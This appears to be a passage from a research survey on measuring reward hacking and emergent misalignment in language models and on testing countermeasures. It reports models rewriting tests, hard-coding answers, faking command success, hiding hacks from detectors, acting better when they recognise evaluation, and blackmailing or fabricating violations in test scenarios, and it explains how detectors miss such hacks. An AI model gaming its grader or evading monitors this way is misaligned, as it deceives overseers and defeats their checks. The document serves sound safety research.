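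A seeded model may also hack differently from one that discovered the exploit itself. In an informal check of one of the Institute's released models, an outside researcher deleted the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. The model failed to solve the problems but still produced the hack in 20 out of 20 samples. This suggests that it was repeating a memorised routine more than searching for weaknesses. A countermeasure that breaks the routine might have no effect on a model that searches.

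Khalifa and colleagues have a similar concern about experiments that ask for hacks or train mostly on curated examples of them. They consider their own 1.2% more natural because o4-mini produced the hacks unprompted, as could happen in any dataset filtered only by test results.

Without planted exploits, a test may contain no hacks at all, as with six of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues tested. Such a test gives no information about a countermeasure, so even an artificial hack, which gives some, is more useful.

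There is also some evidence that results on a seeded exploit carry over to others. After training on the number puzzles, where it hacked by rewriting the test, Qwen2.5-7B hard-coded answers more often on HumanEval, a set of ordinary coding problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, its hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. When the researchers penalised hacks during the puzzle training, hacking on the puzzles fell below 20% and the rate on HumanEval fell to as little as 15%. The penalty therefore reduced hard-coding on coding problems, where it had never applied, but didn't eliminate it.

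A test with a planted exploit can at least expose a countermeasure that doesn't work. If a penalty or a prompt fails against an exploit its designers know about, there is little reason to trust it against unknown ones. Success is weaker evidence, especially if the countermeasure was closely fitted to the planted exploit.

Researchers can reduce this dependence by planting several exploits and designing the countermeasure around only some of them. If hacking falls for those exploits and rises for the others, the countermeasure has only shifted the hacking from some exploits to others. This can happen, as it did when Beigi and colleagues' model switched to whichever loophole remained open.

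Researchers can also search for loopholes that nobody planted. *MiMo-V2.6* describes having an agent look for exploits in the training environments until it could no longer find one that worked. Researchers testing a countermeasure could leave some of those loopholes open without telling the model. They would know what to look for, but the model would have to discover the exploits itself. A weak model might never find what a stronger agent found, which could bring back the floor effect.

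## Telling inability from reluctance and from missed detection

Even with a planted loophole, a hack rate near zero may mean that the model can't hack, that it can but doesn't, or that the detector misses its hacks. Each cause needs a different remedy, so researchers have to find out which one applies.

### Three checks

To test for inability, a researcher can explicitly ask the model to find and use an exploit on the same tasks with the same grader. A model trained to behave well may refuse, so the wording of the request matters. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* uses a request stating that one purpose of the training run is to test environments for weaknesses, and that hacking therefore counts as helpful.

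To test for reluctance, the researcher compares how often the model hacks when asked to with how often it hacks when not asked. A model that hacks often when asked but almost never otherwise can hack but is not inclined to.

To test for missed detection, the researcher runs the detector on rollouts already known to be hacks and counts how many it flags. This check should come before the others, because both hack rates depend on the detector.

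| Known hacks detected | Hack rate when asked | Hack rate when not asked | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Any | Near zero | The detector may be missing hacks | The detector |
| Most | Near zero | Near zero | The model can't find or carry out the exploit | The model or the exploit |
| Most | High | Near zero | The model can hack but doesn't | The tasks or the model's earlier training |
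| Most | High | High | There is no floor | Nothing |

Researchers can also use explicit requests to test whether a model struggles to find an exploit or to carry it out. If the model fails when told to look for a loophole but succeeds when the prompt describes one, its difficulty was only in finding the loophole. Researchers could then keep using that model and supply the exploit themselves.

### Similar ability, different propensity

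EleutherAI's djinn environment, which contains coding problems with 26 types of exploit, allows most of these comparisons. Each problem has a flawed grader and a secure grader, and a program that passes the flawed one but fails the secure one counts as a hack. The easiest exploits only require inserting a particular phrase as a comment. In one of the hardest, the program alters the inputs from which the grader later calculates the expected answers. The problem descriptions also contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

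EleutherAI struggled to produce hacking in reinforcement learning runs that mainly used the Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Varying the mix of exploits, changing the training settings, and giving the model feedback and a second attempt did not solve the problem. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the two graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed, so its growth overstated the hacking.

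Inability can't fully explain these low rates, since the models learned to hack when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that prompt, they probably hacked too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%.

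The two models were about equally able to hack, although Qwen might seem less able from the unasked rates alone. Qwen's low unasked rate was not due to a lack of ability, so replacing Qwen with a larger model would not necessarily have given a countermeasure more hacking to reduce.

Qwen 3 4B failed to find many types of hack, and the researchers judged it not capable enough to study further. It still scored well on one exploit type, in which the grader had too few tests, because its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs and the grader accepted them anyway. A countermeasure that made the model a more careful programmer would have lowered its "hack rate" on those problems, even though there was no hacking to prevent.

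### When asking is not enough

A model that rarely hacks when asked to may still be able to hack. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to replace the grader's comparison functions only after fine-tuning, even though the training examples didn't include that exploit. Merely asking them to do so before the fine-tuning would have suggested that they couldn't.

A low average can also hide exploits that the model already performs well enough for training to reinforce. EleutherAI's notes on *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* describe such a case. EleutherAI built this version of Qwen3-8B in August 2026 and trained it on synthetic documents about exploits, including those in djinn. When asked to hack and told about the flaw in the grader, the model succeeded in 2.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B.

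The successes came mostly from three of the exploit types, and the original model's successes came from the same three. GRPO led the document-trained model to hack almost everywhere within tens of steps on training sets rich in these types, but not on sets where they were rare. At a rate of 2.1%, a step with 256 rollouts would contain about five successful hacks, which is plenty to reinforce. Researchers should break down the rate at which a model hacks on request by exploit type before they conclude that the model is too weak.

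Another way to test ability is to show the model an exploit and ask about it. Beigi and colleagues did this by repeating their questions about flawed solutions during training. While the model answered all the questions correctly for fewer than 10% of the solutions, its later hack rate stayed near the floor. The share of correct answers rose about 40 steps before the hack rate did, and it helped predict future hacking even after they controlled for the current hack rate.

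Questions about example exploits can show that a model recognises an exploit before it uses one, which a count of hacks would not show. But they cover only the exploits in the researchers' examples, and recognising a finished exploit is easier than inventing it.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

When hacks are very rare, counting them directly takes a very large sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains an alternative called importance sampling. The researcher draws samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is more common, then reweights them to correct for the change.

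In a later study, EleutherAI applied this to reward hacking. The researchers assumed that a reasoning model is most likely to hack after reasoning about how to do it. If so, they could start the model's reasoning with a few words about an exploit, let it continue, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself.

They got the opening words from a second model, the donor, in four steps:

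1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning.
2. They let this donor solve the problems with reasoning. It still hacked in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally mentioned the exploit.
3. They used the first few words of that reasoning as the start of the original model's reasoning.
4. They let the original model finish, and recorded whether its program was a successful exploit.

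For one problem, the estimated hack rate is

(1/*m*) × Σ *E*ᵢ × *p*(*y*ᵢ) / *q*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts and *y*ᵢ is the opening used in attempt *i*. *E*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. *p* is the probability that the original model would write *y*ᵢ, and *q* is the probability that the donor would. The rate for a type of exploit is the average over problems.

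Suppose the donor writes a certain opening in one rollout in 100 and the original model writes it in one in 10,000. A hack after that opening has a weight of 0.01. If 40 of 1,000 attempts end in hacks, all with this weight, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.04%. At that rate, the original model alone would produce fewer than one hack on average in 1,000 attempts.

EleutherAI tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B while fine-tuning it to hack with 14 types of exploit. They saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training, and tested them on ten other types. They also ran each checkpoint without the openings, up to 64 times per problem, to measure the real rate of hacking.

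| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate | Estimate ÷ measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

At checkpoint 1, the estimated rate was three hacks in a billion rollouts, about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate of about three in 10,000. A reinforcement learning run with 51,200 rollouts would contain about 15 hacks at the measured rate. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one would be about 1 in 6,500, so a researcher relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that training could not find the exploit.

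The measurement at checkpoint 1 is also uncertain because it rests on only two hacks. By the usual 95% interval for a count of two, the true rate could be about eight times lower, but even that would be more than 10,000 times the estimate.

Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was 1.4, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Both errors are signs that a few attempts with very large weights determined the result. The method is correct on average as long as the donor could produce every opening the original model could. But if the donor almost never produces the openings that usually lead to hacks, nearly every sample gives an estimate that is too low, and a rare sample gives one that is far too high.

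Importance sampling worked better in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which used it to estimate how often models give harmful answers. For most prompts, estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The technique can therefore save many samples when the altered distribution covers the ways the event usually happens, but EleutherAI's openings did not cover them.

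### Early hacks that look like accidents

EleutherAI's researchers looked for the missing routes by searching the reasoning behind real hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 35 of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 32 of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Even at checkpoint 44, where most hacks did include such a word, the first one typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

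Most early hacks seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that exploited the flaw. The donor's openings mentioned the exploit from the start, so they led the model toward deliberate hacking, which was much rarer. The method may have been estimating the probability of deliberate hacking when most actual hacks were accidental, and a longer or better-written opening about cheating would not fix this.

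Reinforcement learning would reward an accidental hack just as much as a deliberate one. Predicting what training will find therefore requires the total rate of hacks, both accidental and deliberate, and a method that covers only deliberate hacks can miss most of them.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that some finished, more capable models acknowledged the rules of a game in their reasoning before breaking them, and explicitly dismissed honest alternatives. The paper argues that hacks are less likely to be accidental as models grow more capable. By the same argument, a weak model's hacks are more likely to be accidental, so a few hacks in its untreated run are poor evidence that it can hack on purpose.

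Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose a method that uses no donors and samples all the text from the original model. It repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem, based on the model's internal activity, more likely to end in the rare event. The method improved estimates on safety-related tasks. It could in principle follow an accidental route to a hack, but only if the model's internal activity distinguished that route before the hack occurred.

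### What the trend could predict

Four of EleutherAI's exploit types never appeared in the measured rollouts before checkpoint 25. In one, the grader leaves the expected answer in a helper module that the program can import. Another lets the program supply its own validator, which can approve everything. The other two require reading the grader's variables while it runs. These types were mostly more complicated than the ones that appeared early.

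The test of these four types used 62 problems, which gave about 4,000 rollouts at each early checkpoint, none with a hack. If the rollouts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate is about 0.08%. At that rate, a training run with 51,200 rollouts on such problems would contain about 40 hacks. The importance-sampling estimates for these types at checkpoints 1 to 15 ranged from about 2 in a trillion to 7 in 100,000. All of them are consistent with seeing no hacks, so the data can't show which, if any, were right.

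The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers used how fast each exploit type's estimate rose over the first few checkpoints to predict whether its hack rate would exceed 10% at some point in training. The estimate rose faster for every type that later passed 10% than for any type that did not. When Claude, rather than the donor, wrote the openings, the predictions were no better than chance.

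EleutherAI acknowledges that this prediction task was easy. It had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that the researchers had not trained on exploits. The method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to hack from models that were not. A developer would need to know which exploits will emerge within one reinforcement learning run, but EleutherAI has not tested the method on such a run.

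### Checking the detector

The accidental hacks also complicate detection. A monitor that searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have missed 35 of the 56 hacks at checkpoint 15.

Gabor and colleagues compared three other detectors on EvilGenie, using the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. For the first, held-out tests, they hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

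The rule flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks, three used shortcuts that worked on many inputs without solving the general problem, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The rule also missed the hard-coded Claude Code programs that failed even the visible tests, and three Claude Code shortcuts that passed every test, including the hidden ones.

The second detector flagged any change to the test files. It can't detect hard-coded answers, which don't change those files. In these runs, it found one hack, in which Gemini CLI removed the time limit from the test script. The program Gemini CLI submitted was still correct. The detector also raised several false alarms when Gemini CLI deleted the script after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up.

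The third detector was a language model judge that read the problem and the final program. On problems with a clear correct answer, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks. GPT-5 missed two hacks on a problem with a faulty test. The judge could not see the tests, so a program written to match the faulty one probably looked like an honest mistake.

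Gabor and colleagues concluded that the judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. The evidence for this is thin. Codex and Claude Code produced only four hacks on the clear problems, and a judge that catches half of hacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also reviewed mainly programs that at least one detector had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every detector missed would usually not have counted as a miss.

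Gabor and colleagues also warn that contest problems are probably easier to judge than larger software projects. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) identifies one way judges fail on longer records of an agent's work. When a user in the record accepted a hacked solution, the judge often treated this as proof that the solution was legitimate.

Researchers therefore need to test a detector on hacks from the environment where they will use it. Wong and colleagues tested each judge in each environment. The judges scored rollouts from 0 to 10, and Wong and colleagues chose a threshold at which about 5% of honest rollouts would count as hacks. They then measured recall, the share of known hacks that scored above the threshold. The judge's instructions explained how the evaluation worked but did not reveal the particular loophole, so the result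 was not limited to hacks the judge had been told about.

Once researchers know the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, they can correct an observed hack rate:

corrected hack rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the correction changes an observed rate of 8% to about 5.5%, and an observed rate of 5% to zero. It is unreliable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate, because small errors in either then change the result a lot.

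Another approach is to measure only the increase in exploit rates during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies models whose grader is a language model that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The paper counts an exploit type as having emerged only when its rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. This keeps the grader's initial mistakes from being counted as hacks, but it doesn't catch hacks that the detector misses.

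The detector's recall can also differ between the treated and untreated models. Suppose both hack in 40% of rollouts, but the countermeasure has taught the treated model to hide its hacks. If the detector catches 90% of the untreated model's hacks and 10% of the treated model's, the observed rates are 36% and 4%, so a countermeasure that prevented no hacking seems to have removed almost nine-tenths of it. Researchers therefore need to measure recall on known hacks from the treated model too. They can try to get these by asking the model to hack, but hacks written on request may be easier to detect than those it would otherwise hide.

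## Floors in the measurement of wider misbehaviour

Some countermeasures, mainly inoculation prompting, are meant to stop reward hacking from leading to other misconduct, whether or not the hacking itself stops. A model that learns to cheat on coding problems may also deceive or blackmail people in situations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A test of whether inoculation prevents this can hit a floor even when the model hacks in nearly every rollout.

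### Hacking has to happen, and it has to spread

Without the countermeasure, the model must learn to hack, and learning to hack must make it misbehave more elsewhere. If runs that never learn to hack show no rise in misconduct, then across a set of training runs

average rise in misconduct = share of runs that learn to hack × rise in misconduct in those runs

Inoculation can remove only the wider misbehaviour that learning to hack adds. Measuring this increase requires a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed, because models also misbehave for reasons unrelated to hacking. Suppose a model hacks close to 100% of the time but misbehaves in 5% of the tests for wider misbehaviour, and the closed-loophole model does so in 4%. Perfect inoculation could then lower the rate by only one percentage point.

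GPT-OSS-120B has shown both kinds of floor. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs with synthetic documents, the model never learned to hack, so there was no hacking that could generalise to other misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), it hacked reliably, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed near zero.

### One scenario behind the score

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the Institute's attempt to reproduce an Anthropic study. They say that models that learned to hack in that study became broadly misaligned.

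They measured misconduct with two sets of questions and two scenarios. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its own versions of the scenarios. In "monitor disruption", a company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In "frame colleague", the model is a trading assistant. It learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it could fabricate the violation.

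The table gives the Institute's published results for models that learned to hack. The models knew about the exploits from documents, the prompt, or both.

| Source of knowledge | Model | Aggregate score | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
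| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, no drift penalty | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, drift penalty | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 10.1% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2% | 44% |
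| Both | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |
| Both | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 5.6% | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3% | 16% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B, run 2 | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The prompt-only rows are the runs that the team picked out as the most egregiously misaligned, so typical runs probably scored lower.

Frame colleague accounts for most of the aggregate in nearly every Olmo run. Each aggregate is the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because the team began with six evaluations and dropped two. In the top row, frame colleague's 65% rate contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points (65 ÷ 6), and the other three rates average only 4%. A countermeasure that only made the model follow trading rules could lower the aggregate from 12.8% to 2.0%, and so appear to fix broad misalignment.

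The closed-loophole versions of Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which reduces the headroom further. The team therefore considered the rise in the top row less clearly significant than its size suggests.

### Six prompts on Olmo-7B

Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation by training Olmo-7B six times, varying the ending of the prompt. Two runs used inoculation prompts in the usual sense, one requesting hacking and the other permitting it. Two endings discouraged hacking, one was neutral, and the sixth run had no added ending.

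The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked for it, but it rarely misbehaved in other ways on most evaluations. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on the monitor disruption and frame colleague evaluations, although inoculation is meant to reduce such misbehaviour. When a reader asked about this apparent conflict with Anthropic's result, the team agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

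At the rates in the table, the experiment had little power to detect a reduction in misbehaviour. The Olmo 7B run with the same drift penalty misbehaved in 2% of monitor disruption tests and 18% of frame colleague tests. Detecting a halving of these rates would take about 2,300 tests per condition for monitor disruption and about 220 for frame colleague, by the sample-size formula used earlier for hack rates.

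Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. The two Olmo 7B runs with documents differed only in their random seeds, yet one scored 65% on frame colleague and the other 39%. If the 39% run had included a useless inoculation prompt, the prompt would have seemed to prevent 40% of the misconduct. The Institute did only one run per prompt, so its experiment is weak evidence both for and against inoculation.

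The drift penalty may also have reduced misconduct. The team later expected more misalignment without it, but the two prompt-only runs of Olmo 7B scored almost the same with and without it.

### A test with room to fail

Jose and Stastny found a setting in which learning to hack did lead to wider misbehaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, told it about the available exploits, and did five runs per condition. Their misalignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages results from the two scenarios and eight ratings from conversations with an automated auditor. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With an inoculation prompt, models hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

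The researchers' main experiment tested another countermeasure, which failed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, higher each time than in any untreated run. If the documents had made no difference, all four treated runs would score above every untreated run by chance about once in 126 times.

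On a model whose hacking doesn't spread, the same documents might well have looked like a success.

The documents had already raised misconduct on monitor disruption before the model learned to hack. In the Institute's work, even documents that only described the exploits raised the aggregate scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. Seeding a model with documents can therefore add misconduct that hacking did not cause. To separate the two effects, researchers can give the closed-loophole model the same documents.

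### Hacking that stays put

The RL-only study trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with many loopholes and no hints about them. Both models learned to hack these tasks and also hacked some unfamiliar ones. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that executes commands with a dummy that always reported success.

Both models scored about zero on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study, except on monitor disruption, where Kimi sometimes misbehaved. It had also done so before training.

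The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by reversing the inoculation prompt, telling the model that hacking was unacceptable and a clear sign of misalignment. The hack rate fell briefly and then recovered, and the misconduct scores hardly changed. An ordinary inoculation prompt tested in this setting would have appeared to work, because the model would have hacked constantly and shown almost no misconduct.

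Another experiment measured a narrower kind of spread, from mildly harmful hacks to seriously harmful ones, in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In one task, a drone inspecting a burnt warehouse earns a point for every hot spot it films. The drone can start fires with a welding torch and delete the log entries that would reveal this.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on about 750 tasks where maximising the reward did at most minor harm, then tested them on tasks where a successful hack required serious harm and evading oversight. When half of the training tasks included oversight, GPT-4.1's hack rate on the test tasks rose from 28% to 78%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose by less. When none of the training tasks included oversight, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 23% to 50%, while GPT-4.1-mini's did not change significantly. A countermeasure tested after training without oversight would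 therefore have an increase of 27 percentage points to reduce in GPT-4.1 and almost none in GPT-4.1-mini.

### Misconduct that the evaluations miss

A misconduct rate can also be low because the evaluation requires a skill the model lacks. The Institute dropped one of Anthropic's evaluations because the model had to decipher rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, before it could misbehave. Most of the open models couldn't do this, so they scored at the floor of 0% whether or not their hacking had made them willing to misbehave.

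Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the Institute's experiments, a misaligned version of Olmo 32B reduced its misconduct more when told it was being evaluated than when told to act ethically, though the samples were small and the team is not confident in the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it. An inoculated model with a low score may therefore still misbehave in situations that the evaluation doesn't include.

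Evaluations can also overstate misalignment. The original judges sometimes marked a small model's garbled or confused answers as misaligned, and the Institute replaced them with a stricter judge. Such false positives make it seem that a countermeasure has room to reduce misalignment, but stopping reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour would not remove them.

### Too small, or trained the wrong way

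Small models may show little spread from one kind of misconduct to others because they lack the capacity to generalise. The spread may instead depend on the training recipe, meaning the data, prompts, algorithm and length of training. If capacity is the obstacle, a test of countermeasures needs a larger model, but if the recipe is, changing it might produce enough spread in a small model for the test to detect a reduction.

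The comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini supports capacity as the explanation, since both models had the same kind of training. A broader study, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), also supports it. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both of their runs, and these had 235 and 671 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67. All of the Institute's models were smaller than those two.

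The training recipe also mattered in that study. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. A test that ends as soon as the model hacks could therefore miss a later rise in misconduct. The Institute evaluated most of its models right after hacking peaked, so it could have missed such a rise. In Jose and Stastny's runs, however, misconduct rose along with hacking and then levelled off.

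Size alone can't explain several other results. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, but its hacking did not spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. The same researchers found that both Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of misconduct, so both models were capable of wider misbehaviour.

Some training methods can also produce wider misbehaviour in small models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B became misaligned in 18% of tests after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Five other combinations of small models and harmful data produced almost no misalignment, which the researchers attribute to the ordinary chat data they mixed in. In an experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, GPT-4.1-mini's misalignment was high enough for a large reduction to be measurable, and inoculation prompting lowered it from about 20% to 3%.

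In the Institute's own results, the 7B Olmo model had higher aggregate scores than the 32B model under the recipe with documents, and lower scores under the recipe with hints in the prompt. Each figure comes from only one or two runs, but the results do not support a simple effect of size.

The evidence suggests that larger models generalise misconduct more readily under some training recipes, and that the recipe often determines whether there is any spread to measure. It is unclear which part of the recipe matters. The Institute's team suggested that more varied exploits might increase spread because a model can't memorise them, but the RL-only study used more varied exploits and found no spread. The team also suggested that weaker open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Anthropic's Claude does. If so, an inoculation prompt would have little to counteract in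 those models.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. The untreated run therefore has to match the treated one even in minor features of the data, such as response length.

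## Testing the same countermeasure on models of different strength

A countermeasure that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, and the most direct way to find out is to test it on both. Researchers give several models the same tasks, loopholes and countermeasure. For each model, they report the hack rate with and without the countermeasure and split both rates by exploit. The split matters because a model can hack often overall but never use a particular exploit, even without the countermeasure, so the test can't show whether the countermeasure reduces that exploit's use.

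### An invented example

Suppose an environment allows two exploits. Exploit A rewrites the test file, and exploit B patches the test framework, which takes more skill. The countermeasure makes the test file read-only. Each rollout contains at most one successful exploit.

| Model | Exploit | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A | 60% | 0% |
| Weak | B | 0% | 0% |
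| Weak | Total | 60% | 0% |
| Strong | A | 50% | 0% |
| Strong | B | 20% | 55% |
| Strong | Total | 70% | 55% |

The countermeasure removes all of the weak model's hacking but only about 21% of the strong model's (15 of 70 percentage points). Both models hack often without it, so checking the total untreated rate would not reveal a floor. The floor is in exploit B, which the weak model never uses, with or without the countermeasure, so its results can't show what happens when a model can switch from A to B.

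Let *a* and *b* be the untreated rates of the two exploits, and *s* the share of blocked A hacks that the model replaces with B hacks. Then

relative reduction = *a*(1 − *s*) / (*a* + *b*)

For the strong model, B rises by 35 points after the countermeasure blocks 50 points of A, so *s* is 0.7 and the reduction is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 21%. For the weak model, *b* and *s* are both zero, so the reduction is 100%.

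Researchers can't measure *s* from an untreated run. Another strong model might use A in 70% of rollouts and never use B, simply because A is easier. Its untreated results would look much like the weak model's, but it could still switch to B once A was blocked. Beigi and colleagues' model switched this way when they closed two of its three loopholes. To find out whether a strong model would switch, researchers have to run the countermeasure on it, or at least close A and ask it to hack.

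Comparing a countermeasure's effect on two models also takes a larger sample than testing it on one. Suppose it lowers the hack rate from 60% to zero in a weak model and from 70% to 20% in a strong one. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the strong model's drop would take about 12 independent rollouts per condition. Distinguishing its 50-point drop from the weak model's 60-point drop would take about 480 per condition. A small study that finds no difference between models is therefore poor evidence that the countermeasure works equally well on both.

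It also helps to include exploits that every model can carry out. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings partly for this reason. In one, a sales agent short of its quota can record an invalid sale. In another, an agent can invent a summary of an article missing from its files. These hacks take little skill, so differences between models should mostly reflect their propensity to hack. However, such simple settings may miss the more complex hacks of strong models.

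The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model hacked more often, by 32% to 170%. But the models without that training had more trouble making progress on the task with the missing article, and a model can't hack if it doesn't get far enough in the task, so part of the increase may come from greater capability.

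### An average over 13 models

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Their hack rates ranged from zero to 13.9%. Stricter grading, checks on intermediate steps, randomised outputs and reduced file access together lowered the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%.

The paper gives the hardened rate only as an average, which gives no information about the two models that had no hacks to remove. The table groups the models by their rates without hardening. The last column shows each group's share of the sum of these 13 rates.

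| Models | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Share of hacking on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2–1.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6–0.9% | 3.4–4.1% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9–4.6% | 8.2–9.7% | 14% |
| o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 6.8–13.9% | 12.4–22.3% | 81% |

The average on standard tasks depends little on the six models in the first two rows, which add only about 0.2 percentage points to it even though they are nearly half of the 13 models. If hardening had stopped every hack by the other seven and had no effect on these six, the average would still have fallen to about 0.2%. This calculation is rough. The simple average of the standard rates is 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably comes from a different mix of tasks.

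The models also used different exploits. The four with hacking rates just under 1% mostly copied answers from leftover grading data. The most frequent hackers, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mainly tampered with the evaluation or skipped required steps and made up the results. Reducing file access, which removes the leftover data, lowered the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 4.1% when Thaman applied it alone. This restriction might have stopped nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's hacks but few of R1-Zero's, so a researcher who tested only V3 could have mistaken it for a complete solution.

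The harder tasks had the same loopholes, but honest solutions took more work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked in 1.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.2%, up from zero for both on the standard tasks. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, since the zeros are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%. However, the rate rose in all 13 models, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely. The two Claude models may therefore have scored zero on the standard tasks partly because those tasks were easy.

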